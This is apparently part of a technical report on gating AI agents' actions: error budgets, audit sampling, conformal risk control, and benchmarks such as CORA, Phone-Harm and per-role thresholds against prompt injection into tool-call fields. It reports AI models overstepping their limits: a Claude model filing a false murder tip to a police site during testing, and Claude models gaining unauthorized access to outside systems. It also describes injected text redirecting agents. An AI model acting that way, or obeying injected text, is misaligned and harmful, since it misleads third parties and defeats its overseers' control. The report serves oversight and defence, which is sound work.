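Neither company's account includes outcome data on tying autonomy to an error budget. Google does report outcomes for tools that help engineers diagnose faults but leave the decisions to people. Tools that suggested causes cut the average time to bring an incident under control by 10% in controlled comparisons, and automatically assembled dashboards cut it by about 44% for the incidents they supported. Microsoft reports that *Agent SRE* passes 1,257 software tests, which is evidence that the code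 works as its developers intended, but not that agents using it make fewer mistakes. The case for giving agents error budgets currently rests on the record of error budgets in ordinary software, where errors are much easier to count.

### Errors that nobody logs

When a web request fails, the server usually returns an error code, which GitLab counts automatically. A refund to the wrong customer produces no error code, because the payment system did exactly what the agent asked. Microsoft's documentation for *Agent SRE* gives the example of a monitoring dashboard that shows everything working normally just after an agent has approved a fraudulent transaction. Agent SRE doesn't detect such errors by itself, and in its introductory example the developer's code has to report whether each task succeeded.

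Thurgood's policy covers some undercounting. The team must work on reliability if misclassified errors would have caused the service to miss its objective had they been counted against the budget, but someone has to find those errors first.

An agent's mistake can stay hidden for months. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, stating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the false tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, after 81 days. The website had marked the tip as spam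 and never forwarded it to investigators.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The case involved a test, not a customer's agent, but it shows that a 28-day budget can do little about a mistake that takes 72 days to find, because the error left the window over six weeks earlier. If the company counts the error on the day it happened, the discovery cannot affect the current gate, but if it counts the error on the day someone found it, the gate may restrict agents that have since improved. At an error rate of 1%, the company's agents would make 7,200 errors in 72 days, about 26 times the budget.

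Even a deliberate search can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because it had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. After finding that incident in August, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This review found all four incidents and no others as serious.

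Customers would help the company find some errors, since a person who doesn't receive a refund will probably complain, but a person who receives one by mistake may not. If complaints and other reports reveal only half of all errors, a recorded total of 280 means there were really 560.

### What an audit can show

To measure errors that nobody reports, the company can have people check a random sample of actions. If the true error rate is r, the chance that n independently chosen actions contain no errors is (1 − r)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the company needs a sample large enough that a clean result would have at most a 5% chance if the rate were 0.1%:

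0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The company therefore has to audit about 3,000 actions and find no errors. At one minute and $4 each, that takes 50 hours and costs $12,000, compared with about $1.1 million to review all 280,000 actions in the period. Escalated actions don't need a second check, which slightly reduces the number of audits. If the gate executes 80% of proposed actions, a joint error rate below 0.1% requires a selective risk below 0.125%, and about 2,400 audits of executed actions with no errors are enough to show that.

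A good agent can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half of what the objective allows, a sample of 3,000 actions has only a 22% chance of containing no errors. If the auditors find one error, the company needs about 4,700 audited actions in total to support the same claim.

The audit is also slow to detect a change. Spread over 28 days, 3,000 audits come to about 107 a day. At an error rate of 0.1%, auditors would find at least one error on about one day in ten, so a single error is weak evidence that anything has changed. Two in one day would be much stronger evidence. But if the rate jumped to 1%, auditors would wait about three and a half days on average for a day with at least two errors, and an unspent budget would run out in 2.8 days.

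Published tests of agents working with reviewers are far from demonstrating 99.9% reliability. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on questions about patients' medical records, using 750 cases. For each system, they chose the cheapest review policy that met a 76% reliability target, then checked it on cases they had held back. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases respectively to meet the target. Even 750 error-free cases could only have shown an error rate below about 0.4%, whereas 99.9% reliability requires a rate of 0.1% or less.

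Google reduces the work of checking by combining automatic and human labels. In the system Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe, software labels large numbers of past incidents, experts check a varied sample, and their answers are used to correct the automatic labels. Engineers also accept, change or reject suggested labels when they close an incident. The company's reviewers could similarly record whether each escalated action was right. Those records would not replace an audit of executed actions, because they would cover only the actions the gate escalated as doubtful.

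### Whether a budget licenses harm

An explicit budget of 280 errors lets customers and managers argue about whether that is too many, and the company can make the gate respond when the agents exceed it. The budget can look like permission to wrong 280 customers, but any gate that executes a large number of uncertain actions will let some errors through, and human reviewers make mistakes too. A 99% confidence threshold also permits errors, up to 100 a day for this company, without requiring anyone to state the number.

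The reply is convincing for mistakes the company can find, correct and pay for, such as a small refund issued under the wrong reason code. But it doesn't justify using up the rest of the error budget. Even if the agents have made only 80 errors by the end of the period, a refund with an expected loss of $8 is still worth a $4 review.

A company can reduce the error rate for some actions to zero, or close to it, by removing the agent's ability to perform them. After the false tip, the Philadelphia police called on technology companies to take all necessary steps to prevent such submissions. An agent that tests websites doesn't need to be able to submit forms to the police, so the company can block those submissions instead of budgeting for errors. Microsoft's toolkit also allows rules that apply regardless of how much error budget remains. In one sample policy, an agent always needs two people's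 approval to delete a record.

The reply also fails when the company can't detect the harm, because it then has no error count to check against the budget. A single total can also hide a kind of action that often goes wrong. GitLab's handbook compares one part of its service where 500 of 1,000 requests were too slow with another where 9,000 of 99,000 were. It recommends fixing the second first, because that saves more of the budget. If the company's agents closed ten accounts a day and got half of them wrong, those five errors would fit within the daily allowance of ten. This is one reason to give dangerous actions a separate budget.

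The reply also doesn't cover harm so severe that one case is too many, such as publishing the whole customer database. The budget would count that as one of 280 allowed errors, and only after it had happened. A far stricter objective would not help much, because the company could not verify it in time. To show that such an event happens less than once in a million actions, the company would need to audit about three million actions without finding one, which is everything its agents do in 300 days.

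## Setting the threshold with conformal risk control

The company can use conformal risk control to set its threshold in advance, rather than waiting for errors to use up a budget. The method uses labelled past cases to keep the expected error rate on new cases under a cap. In *Conformal Risk Control* (2024), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed it from conformal prediction, a family of methods dating from the late 1990s that can guarantee an error rate for the output of any model, even a poor one.

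### Counting past errors

Suppose the company wants a joint error rate of at most 1%. It draws 999 proposed actions at random from recent weeks, including ones the gate executed, and reviewers mark each as right or wrong. At $4 a review, this costs about $4,000. For every possible threshold, the company counts the wrong actions that score above it, which are the errors the gate would have let through. It then takes the most permissive threshold that satisfies

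(errors + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ cap

where n is the number of labelled actions. With n = 999, nine errors may pass, because 10/1,000 is exactly 1%. If 3% of the agents' proposals are wrong, the sample contains about 30 errors, and the threshold is the score of the tenth most confident one. The gate executes only actions that score higher than that.

With n = 99, no errors may pass, because 1/100 already equals the 1% cap. With n = 50, even a threshold that lets no errors through gives 1/51, or about 2%, so the method can't certify any threshold at 1%. The cap can't be lower than 1/(n + 1). If the company wants a lower cap, it can still stop every action, which has a known error rate of zero, as Yu and colleagues note. The company's own objective of 99.9% means a cap of 0.1%, so it needs at least 999 labelled actions. With exactly 999, it can't let any past errors through. To let nine through, it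 needs 9,999, which cost about $40,000 to label.

The guarantee doesn't require calibrated scores. If they are all three points too high, the tenth most confident error also scores three points higher, and the threshold moves up with it. The guarantee also holds when the scores rank actions badly, but the gate then escalates many correct actions, because some wrong actions score very high and the threshold has to be very high too.

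### Why the count works

Suppose someone shuffles the next action in with the 999 past ones and knows which of the 1,000 are wrong. They could choose the most permissive threshold that lets through at most ten errors. If the actions are exchangeable, the next action is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance that it is one of the errors let through is at most 1%.

The company doesn't know whether the next action is wrong, so the formula adds 1 to the errors to cover the worst case, in which the action is wrong and passes. The resulting threshold is at least as strict as the one the company would choose if it knew, so it can't let more errors through.

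The argument fails if the next action doesn't resemble the past ones, if the labelled sample contains only escalated actions, or if the actions in the sample depend on each other. *CASEL* takes one calibration record from each run to avoid this dependence.

Its last step also requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. The joint error rate meets this condition because raising the threshold can only remove actions from those the gate executes. Selective risk can fail it, because the remaining actions may have a higher error rate. Suppose 100 actions score above 95% and two of them are wrong, so the selective risk is 2%. If 50 of them score above 97%, including both wrong ones, raising the threshold to 97% increases the selective risk to 4%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the loss can rise in this way, the expected loss under their rule can come arbitrarily close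 to the maximum, whatever the cap.

*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) partly solves this problem with a bound on selective risk. The bound varies with the stability of the chosen threshold, meaning how little the threshold depends on any one past case. The company could estimate that stability by repeatedly resampling its labelled data.

### An expected rate or a probable one

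The 1% guarantee also averages over possible samples of past cases, so the true error rate of the company's own gate may be above or below 1%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that running the procedure twice, with a new sample each time, would give two different true error rates. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, the rate follows a Beta distribution if the cases are independent and no two scores are tied.

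For the company's sample of 999, that distribution has a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The gate's true error rate has a 46% chance of being above 1% and a 5% chance of being above about 1.57%. At 1.57%, the agents would make 157 errors a day instead of 100 until the company replaced the threshold. With 9,999 labelled actions, the standard deviation falls to 0.1 points.

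Experiments by Angelopoulos and colleagues show a similar spread. In one, a model marks the pixels in an image that show a gut polyp, and the loss is the share of those pixels it misses. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% cap, the average loss over 1,000 random splits was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

A company that wants more assurance about its own gate can use a method with a high-probability guarantee. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) replaces the average over calibration samples with a promise that the true rate will be under the cap for all but a small share of them, such as 5%. The company gets this by comparing the cap with a cautious upper estimate of the error rate instead of the observed rate. These are the numbers of past errors that may pass at a cap of 1%:

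| Labelled actions | Expected rate under 1% | Rate under 1% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |
| 99 | 0 | No valid threshold |
| 299 | 2 | 0 |
| 999 | 9 | 4 |
| 9,999 | 99 | 83 |

The audit in the previous section, which needed about 3,000 error-free actions to support an error rate below 0.1%, is the simplest case of this second kind of guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues' method gets close to its cap much faster as the sample grows, and they consider its guarantee easier for non-statisticians to interpret. The second guarantee is probably worth the extra labels for the company, which will run one gate on hundreds of thousands of actions and can't rely on results averaging out over many calibration samples.

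*Learn then Test* (2021) extends high-probability guarantees to selective risk. For each threshold, it uses labelled data to test the hypothesis that the error rate is too high, and accepts the threshold only if it can reject that hypothesis. For selective risk, the test uses only past actions that score above the threshold. If 600 of the company's 999 actions do, at most one of those 600 can be wrong for the company to have 95% confidence that the selective risk is below 1%. Testing many thresholds increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck, so the procedure has to correct for that.

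At low error caps, the number of past actions needed depends heavily on the choice of statistical bound. *CASEL* also controls selective risk, but uses Hoeffding's inequality, which adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed error rate, where δ is the accepted chance of failure and n is the number of past actions that pass the threshold. Certifying a threshold at a 1% cap with 95% confidence then needs about 15,000 passing actions, even if none were errors, while the exact binomial calculation in *Learn then Test* needs 299.

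### CORA, a gate for phone agents

CORA, the gate that Feng and colleagues built for agents that tap, type and swipe on a phone, uses the rule for the expected rate. Its Guardian, a 9-billion-parameter vision-language model with a small added output layer, reads the user's goal, the screen, the recent history and the proposed action, and gives the action a risk score from 0 to 1. Feng and colleagues trained the Guardian on 1,588 steps, about half of them harmful, so its score probably overstates the risk of ordinary actions. The score would therefore be a poor choice for the cost formula, but conformal risk control only needs it to rank actions well.

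The Guardian's input includes the action, so it can distinguish a tap on "Cancel" from a tap on "Confirm Transfer" on the same screen. Without the action in the input, the gate executed fewer actions at every fixed threshold tested. At a threshold of 0.5, it executed 80.5% of actions instead of 85.8%.

On 1,075 held-out steps with a cap of 5%, calibration set the risk threshold at 0.952. The gate executed 90.0% of the actions, and 2.4% of all actions were both harmful and executed. Feng and colleagues compared this with fixed thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, which also stayed under the cap but executed at most 89.0%. They conclude that no fixed threshold can match the calibrated one, but they tried none above 0.9, and a fixed threshold of 0.952 would have produced identical decisions. The advantage of calibration is that it gives a reason to choose 0.952 before anyone sees the results.

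The gate sends rejected actions to another model, the Diagnostician, which Feng and colleagues trained on 502 examples. The Diagnostician writes an explanation, names the type of harm and recommends one of three responses: abort the task, ask the user to confirm, or have the agent reconsider. In their examples, CORA aborts a request to share a document of passwords through a public link and asks the user before making a one-tap purchase.

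In a test of the Diagnostician with the same threshold and the same number of held-out steps, 93.3% of actions ran and harm reached 5.67%, above the 5% cap. These figures probably include rejected actions that ran after the Diagnostician handled them. If both tests used the same steps, about 36 more actions ran in this one, and about 35 of them were harmful. The calibration formula counts only the actions that the gate executes, so the guarantee doesn't cover what happens to an action after the gate rejects it.

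### CORA's results on Phone-Harm

Feng and colleagues also built Phone-Harm, a benchmark with 150 harmful and 150 benign phone tasks. The harmful tasks divide equally into misuse, where the user asks for something harmful; injection, where text on the screen tries to redirect the agent; and misbehavior, where the agent makes a dangerous mistake on an innocent task. These are the results on the harmful tasks for CORA, which wraps the phone agent AutoGLM, and for four agents without a gate:

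| System | Harmful and executed, share of all steps | Steps executed | Harmful share of executed steps | Steps sent to the Diagnostician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.40% | 37.50% | 0.34% | 0.80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84% | 43.33% | 0.58% | 7.69% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 5.73% | 54.55% | 11.82% | 7.69% |
| AutoGLM | 3.58% | 44.44% | 6.42% | 1.58% |
| CORA | 4.37% | 79.80% | 5.34% | 19.23% |

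The column headings follow the definitions in the paper's appendix rather than the names in its main text. The main text calls the share of steps executed the "goal achievement rate", although this share doesn't measure whether the agent achieved its goal. CORA therefore executed 79.8% of the steps in tasks designed to be harmful. The "over-intervention rate" in the last column counts every step sent to the Diagnostician, whether or not it was harmful.

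CORA's harm rate is higher than that of AutoGLM without a gate, but its harm as a share of executed steps is slightly lower. CORA's harm rate is also about eleven times that of GPT-5 mini. Feng and colleagues attribute the low rates of GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash to extreme caution or to tasks that ended early.

Even that comparison is doubtful, because some of the figures for the other systems are inconsistent with the stated definitions. GPT-5 mini's harm is lower as a share of executed steps than as a share of all steps, which is arithmetically impossible. AutoGLM's measured harm rose from 3.58% to 24.37% with a keyword filter added, although the filter could only block actions.

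A system that caps the joint error rate but promises users a limit on selective risk can break that promise. On Phone-Harm, CORA reports a joint error rate of 4.37% and a selective risk of 5.34%, so it would meet a 5% limit on the joint rate but exceed the same limit on selective risk.

Phone-Harm can't confirm or refute the guarantee. People wrote its tasks independently of the training and calibration data to prevent leakage between them. This makes it a fairer test of how well the Guardian handles new situations, but it also means the tasks aren't exchangeable with the calibration cases, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

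On the benign tasks, the gate sent only 0.42% of steps to the Diagnostician, which suggests it would rarely interrupt ordinary use. CORA did much worse on MobileRisk, an outside benchmark, where it caught 76% of the unsafe cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones. The only direct test of task completion used 20 everyday tasks, of which CORA completed eight and an earlier AutoGLM setup completed six.

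### The least a gate must escalate

No choice of threshold can meet every cap. Let m be the share of proposed actions that are wrong, a the cap on selective risk and x the share of actions the gate escalates. At most a share a of the executed actions may be wrong, and at worst every escalated action is wrong, so

m ≤ a(1 − x) + x, and therefore x ≥ (m − a)/(1 − a)

If 3% of the company's proposals are wrong and the cap is 1%, the gate must escalate at least 0.02/0.99 of them, about 2%, or 202 actions a day. GPT-5.2-Codex failed 65% of the programming tasks in Kaddour and colleagues' test, so a gate on its solutions would have to escalate at least 65% of them to meet the same cap.

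The gate reaches this minimum only if its score is perfect and it escalates nothing but errors. If the score is unrelated to whether an action is correct, 3% of the executed actions are wrong no matter how few the gate executes, so it can meet a 1% cap on selective risk only by escalating everything. A 1% cap on the joint rate is easier to meet, because the company could execute a random third of its actions, although each would still have a 3% chance of being wrong.

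*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses this minimum as a first check before calibration. A 72-billion-parameter model had an average loss of 24% when it picked out names of people, places and organizations in news text. To meet a 10% cap, any gate would have to escalate at least 15.6% of the model's outputs. For a 3-billion-parameter model with a loss of 42%, the minimum is 35.6%.

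### How often a cap can be certified

Kotte then tested how often a threshold can be certified in practice. The study covered 716 configurations, each combining a model, a dataset, a confidence score and a cap on selective risk between 5% and 20%. The six open models ranged from 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the tasks were finding names, answering questions, classifying inputs and extracting data into JSON. A configuration counted as certified if some threshold kept selective risk under the cap with 90% confidence.

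Kotte compared three ways of making that calculation. Hoeffding's bound uses a margin that depends only on the number of cases. Bernstein's bound has a smaller margin when the losses vary little. The third method works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1, that the loss on each past case will be below the cap. If the true risk were at or above the cap, the stake would have at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold, so tenfold growth is good evidence that the threshold is safe.

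| Method | Configurations certified | Share certified with 10% of the data for calibration | Average escalation where all three certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 51 (7.1%) | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| Bernstein | 72 (10.1%) | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| Betting | 80 (11.2%) | 4.2% | 6.2% |

None of the certified configurations exceeded its cap on the test data. Over five random splits, the betting method certified 409 configurations and only one exceeded its cap, far below the 10% that the guarantee allows. The certificates were therefore reliable, but in almost 90% of cases even the best method couldn't issue one.

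Most certificates went to models that hardly needed a gate. The betting method issued 80 certificates, 72 of them for configurations whose losses varied little, which was typical only of the JSON task. The average loss on that task was 3.3%, already below every cap, and the gate escalated nothing. On a set of search-engine questions with an average loss of 80%, no method certified any configuration, even at a cap of 20%. Combining several confidence scores into one produced no certificates beyond those obtained with single scores.

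Looser caps helped somewhat. With a cap of 40%, the best method certified 28% of configurations for finding names, 19% for classification and 13% for answering questions. A more accurate model also helps, because it lowers m. The average loss fell from 49% with the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 36% with the 14-billion-parameter version. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so more configurations would probably be certified on these tasks with current models. The certificates are valid only for data like the calibration data, and most failed when Kotte applied them to a different dataset.

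If the cap is above the agents' ordinary error rate, the rule instead escalates almost nothing, because it picks the most permissive threshold available. Wang and colleagues tested conformal risk control in a comparison of act-or-defer systems on six benchmarks, with caps between 22% and 77%, all higher than the agents' final error rates. The method acted on at least 99.9% of cases in every benchmark. If the company set a cap of 5% when only 3% of its proposals are wrong, its gate would execute nearly everything, including refunds that were well worth a $4 review.

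### Acting or deferring after a debate

Several models can debate a question and act once they agree, but they sometimes agree on a wrong answer. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three models debate multiple-choice questions over four rounds. When the models initially disagreed, 24% of debates ended with all three giving the same wrong answer.

Their system averages the probabilities that the models give each option. It keeps every option whose average is above a cut-off, which it sets with labelled past questions so that the right answer is kept at least 95% of the time. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, it sends them to a person as a shortlist, and if none do, a person reviews the whole question.

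This rule would have escalated 81.9% of the 586 debates that ended in a unanimous wrong answer and 31.9% of the debates that ended in a unanimous right answer. A plain threshold of 95% on the highest average probability did about as well, escalating 79.4% of the wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones, but it lacks the conformal method's shortlist and guarantee.

That guarantee sets a 5% limit on how often the right answer is missing from the options kept, but it doesn't directly limit how often the system is wrong when it acts. If the system acts on a wrong answer, the right one must be missing, so the system can act and be wrong in at most 5% of all cases. It acted on only 6.2% of legal questions, so the limit would allow about four-fifths of those actions to be wrong. It was right on 90% of the legal questions it settled before the last round. The guarantee also applies only to a round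 chosen in advance, while in that test the system acted as soon as a single option remained.

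## When a cap and a threshold agree, and how unequal harm separates them

If the scores are calibrated and every error does the same harm, the best way to stay under a cap on the number of mistakes is to apply a threshold to each action, just as it is when each mistake carries a penalty.

Let e be an action's error probability, which is 1 minus its confidence score. The company wants to keep the sum of e over the executed actions under a cap while escalating as few actions as possible.

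If a gate executes a refund with e = 5% and escalates an email with e = 1%, swapping the two decisions lowers the expected number of errors by 0.04 without changing the number of escalations. The company can repeat such swaps until no executed action is riskier than any escalated one, which makes the gate a threshold. To escalate as little as possible, the gate executes actions from safest to riskiest until the next one would take the expected number of errors over the cap. The error probability at that point is the cut-off, so the cap determines where it falls. If several actions tie at the cut-off, the gate can pick among them at random.

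The swaps depend only on the order of the scores. Calibration lets the company work out the expected number of errors, and therefore where to stop.

*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) proves a more general version for classifiers that may decline to answer. It compares three goals: minimizing total loss when each refusal carries a penalty, answering as many cases as possible under a cap on selective risk, and minimizing selective risk while answering a fixed share of cases. All three lead to the same strategy, which is to answer when a suitable measure of uncertainty is below a cut-off and to choose at random whether to answer when it is exactly at the cut-off.

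### Fixing the number of reviews

A company with four reviewers may prefer to fix the number of escalations. If the reviewers can check 2,000 actions a day, the gate should send them the 2,000 riskiest, by the same swapping argument. This keeps the workload steady but puts no limit on errors. If every action becomes twice as likely to be wrong, the reviewers still see 2,000 actions and the expected number of errors among the other 8,000 doubles.

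Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, set a fixed escalation rate for agents that operate a computer. A small model starts each task and hands it to a stronger one, Claude Opus 5, when its internal activations look more like those from its past failures than its past successes. The cut-off is a quantile of past scores for this resemblance, such as the score that 40% of past tasks exceeded, so the scores only have to rank tasks and needn't be probabilities. For handovers before a task starts, and under an assumption about how the activations are distributed, they prove that no other rule with the same information and escalation rate hands over more of the tasks the small model would fail.

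On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, LEASH raised the success rates of the four small models tested by 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points over random handovers made at about the same rate. The largest gain was for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which reached 73.7% instead of 61.7%. About half of that gain probably came from a separate feature, in which the small model keeps monitoring the strong one after the handover, because the success rate without it was 67.9%. The score predicts only whether the small model will fail, but a handover is wasted if the strong model would fail too.

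### When the volume changes

Suppose the company's agents propose 1,000 actions with three levels of risk. One gate caps expected errors at three. Another uses a 99% confidence threshold, because a review costs $4 and an error costs $400.

| Chance of error | Actions | Expected errors if all run | Cap of three errors | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 0.9 | Execute | Execute |
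| 2% | 90 | 1.8 | Execute | Escalate |
| 20% | 10 | 2.0 | Escalate | Escalate |

The gate with the cap escalates 10 actions, with 2.7 expected errors and a total cost of $1,120. The gate with the threshold escalates 100 actions, with 0.9 expected errors and a total cost of $760. The cap leaves room for another 0.3 expected errors, enough to let one of the ten riskiest actions skip review, but the expected loss on that action is $80, so the company should review it anyway.

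The two gates disagree because the cap implies a different cost per error than the threshold does. Executing an action with a 2% chance of error makes sense only if an error costs less than $200, since 4/200 is 2%, and escalating one with a 20% chance makes sense only if an error costs more than $20. A cap of three therefore leads to the same decisions as any error cost between $20 and $200. If the company loses $400 per error, it should lower the cap to 0.9 so that the two gates agree on every action.

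The cap and the threshold stop agreeing when the volume changes. Suppose the agents propose 2,000 actions with the same mix of risks. The gate with the 99% threshold executes 1,800 of them, which doubles its expected errors to 1.8. Under the cap of three expected errors, the safest group uses up 1.8, and the remaining 1.2 cover only 60 of the 180 actions with a 2% chance of error. The gate with the cap now escalates 140 actions, including 120 of a kind it executed when volume was lower.

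At 10,000 actions, the cap becomes wasteful. The 9,000 actions in the safest group would alone produce nine expected errors, which exceeds the cap, so the gate can execute only 3,000 of them. For each of the other 6,000, the company pays $4 for a review that avoids an expected loss of 40 cents.

A cap on the joint error rate, such as 0.3%, wouldn't tighten in this way, because the number of errors it allows grows with the number of actions. The gate's decisions stay the same as long as the mix of risks does. But if the 2% group grew from 90 to 290 of the 1,000 actions, and the safest group shrank by 200, a gate with that cap would execute only 115 of the 290.

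A government faces the same choice when it decides whether to tax each ton of pollution or fix the total. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), showed that the two policies are equivalent if the regulator knows all the costs and benefits. When costs are uncertain, the advantage of prices over quantities in his model is σ²(B″ + C″)/2C″², where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, C″ is how steeply the cost of each further unit of clean air rises, and B″, which is negative, is how steeply its benefit falls. Fixing the quantity is therefore better when the marginal benefit falls faster than the marginal cost rises. For the company, a threshold puts a price on each error and a cap fixes the number of errors, but the company is uncertain how many reviews it will take to prevent an error. The threshold is better if the hundredth wrong refund does as much harm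 as the first. The cap is better if harm jumps at some point, for example because the payment provider suspends the company's account after 300 wrong refunds. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, points out that Weitzman's result assumes the regulator can assign probabilities to the possible costs and benefits, which may be hard for a company with a new kind of agent.

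### Probability times harm

So far every error has cost $400. Suppose instead that a wrong $5 refund costs the company $5 and wrongly closing a customer's account costs it $20,000. A refund with a 10% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of 50 cents, while an account closure with a 0.1% chance has an expected loss of $20. If a review costs $4, the gate should execute the refund and escalate the closure. A gate that caps the number of errors would execute the closure first, because it is less likely to be wrong. With a 99% confidence threshold for all actions, the gate would escalate the refund and execute the closure, and both decisions would be wrong.

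The remedy is to multiply each action's error probability e by the harm h that an error would do. If the company caps total expected harm, the swapping argument works as before with e × h in place of e. Kotte notes that a cut-off on each case's expected loss is the optimal rule in classical reject-option theory. The cost formula likewise changes, so the gate should escalate when e × h is more than the cost of a review. The confidence threshold becomes 1 − 4/20,000, or 99.98%, for account closures and 1 − 4/5, or 20%, for $5 refunds.

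*CASEL* compares such rules in a simulation of 6,000 runs, each with 20 actions, and repeats the simulation 20 times. Of the actions, 58% only read data, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. Each rule could have an action checked, try it in a sandbox if it was reversible, or ask a person to approve it if it was irreversible and serious enough. The researchers set the rules to use the same amount of computation, and counted a run as harmful if at least one failed action had a harm of 0.45 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

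| Gate | Harmful runs | Average harm per run | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 0.428 | 0% |
| Ranks by error probability | 14.8% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Ranks by harm if wrong | 4.4% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Ranks by probability × harm | 5.8% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
| *CASEL* | 7.0% | 0.123 | 8.7% |
| *CASEL* with a risk budget for each run | 11.8% | 0.167 | 4.3% |

Ranking by the product gave the lowest average harm. *CASEL* came close with about 30% fewer approvals, because it also weighs the cost of each kind of check. The gate that ranked by error probability completed more tasks without any error (48.8%, against 46.3% for the product), so a company that measured only task success would have chosen the more harmful gate. The simulation assumes how well each check works (human approval, for example, removes 96% of failures), so the results compare ways of allocating scrutiny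 and don't predict how much harm a real company would avoid.

The per-run budget did worse because it didn't reserve its allowance for the safest actions. It added up the estimated risk of the actions it executed directly. Once the total reached a limit, it escalated whatever came next, so late in a run it used computing power on low-risk actions. A company that executes everything until its monthly error budget is gone makes the same mistake by using the budget on the earliest actions. In *CASEL*'s simulation the waste was in computing, because the budgeted version did about as well as the ordinary one for the same number of human approvals.

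### Averages that hide a rare field

A gate that rates some errors as worse than others can still fail to limit the worse ones if its cap applies to an average. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem within a single tool call. For example, an agent may use text from a web page in the body of an email, but the page should never determine the recipient. The paper assigns each argument, or field, a role, such as target (the recipient or account), credential, command or content. It counts a violation when untrusted text changes a field against the user's intention and the gate lets the new value through.

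Suppose a role makes up a share p of all fields, and the gate keeps violations under a cap a across all fields together. The role's own violation rate v contributes p × v to the average, and the other roles can't contribute less than zero, so

p × v ≤ a, and therefore v ≤ a/p

The role reaches this limit if all the violations occur in it. In the researchers' data, target fields were about 12% of the total, so a 1% cap allows a violation rate of 1%/0.12, or about 8%, in the fields that decide where the money or the message goes. To guarantee 1% for targets through the overall average, the company would have to lower the overall cap to 0.12%. It would then block more harmless fields even if nobody tampered with a target. The same arithmetic applies to the mismatch Yu and colleagues found between harm per step and harm per run.

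InjecAgent is a benchmark of attacks hidden in the text an agent reads. On this benchmark, a gate with a 10% cap on all fields had an overall violation rate of only 2.9%, but it let through every target field that an attacker had changed. The cap was probably too loose to restrict anything. Judged by the overall rate alone, the gate would have seemed to work well.

Giving target errors more weight in the average did not solve the problem. On AgentDojo, the researchers tried four ways of combining errors into one loss, including weighting by risk and by rarity, and each time set a single threshold meant to keep target violations below 1%. The violation rate rose as high as 21.2%, and one combination cut task success to 0.4% for one of the six models. The score measured only how strongly untrusted text had influenced a field, so changing the weights moved the cut-off for all fields together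 and couldn't make the gate stricter about recipients than about message text. The result therefore doesn't contradict the argument for multiplying probability by harm.

Rahman and colleagues instead use conformal risk control to calibrate a separate threshold for each role. Reliability engineers similarly set separate objectives for different classes of request. Google's *Implementing SLOs* gives the example of 99.99% availability for premium customers and 99.9% for free ones.

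With separate thresholds, target violations stayed between 0% and 0.3% for all six models, but the agents completed far fewer tasks. These figures are averages over the six models and come from replaying recorded runs. An attack counts as successful if it compromises any high-risk field.

| Gate | Successful attacks | Tasks completed if the gate rejects flagged calls | Tasks completed if it restores flagged fields | Harmless fields changed or blocked |
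|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One conformal threshold, 10% cap | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Fixed threshold applied to each argument | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| Conformal threshold for each role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The gate with a single conformal threshold had a much looser cap, so its higher attack rate isn't a fair measure of how many more attacks averaging lets through. The comparison with the fixed threshold is more useful. Separate conformal thresholds stopped the remaining 2.1% of attacks, but the agents' task completion rate fell by 7 to 17 percentage points, and the gate interfered with nearly five times as many harmless fields. A replay can't show whether a real agent would find another way to finish after being blocked. A better detector would also help, since the one tested had an AUROC of only 0.71 for target fields.

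A gate can meet even a separate cap for each role while letting attacks through, because the rate includes fields that nobody attacked. Attackers had tampered with 85% to 94% of the target fields in the benchmark. If they tampered with only 1% of the company's fields, a gate that let every attack through would still meet a 1% cap. Rahman and colleagues show that calibrating only on attacked fields avoids this, but the company then needs enough recorded attacks to calibrate with.

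### Actions that a statistical budget can't cover

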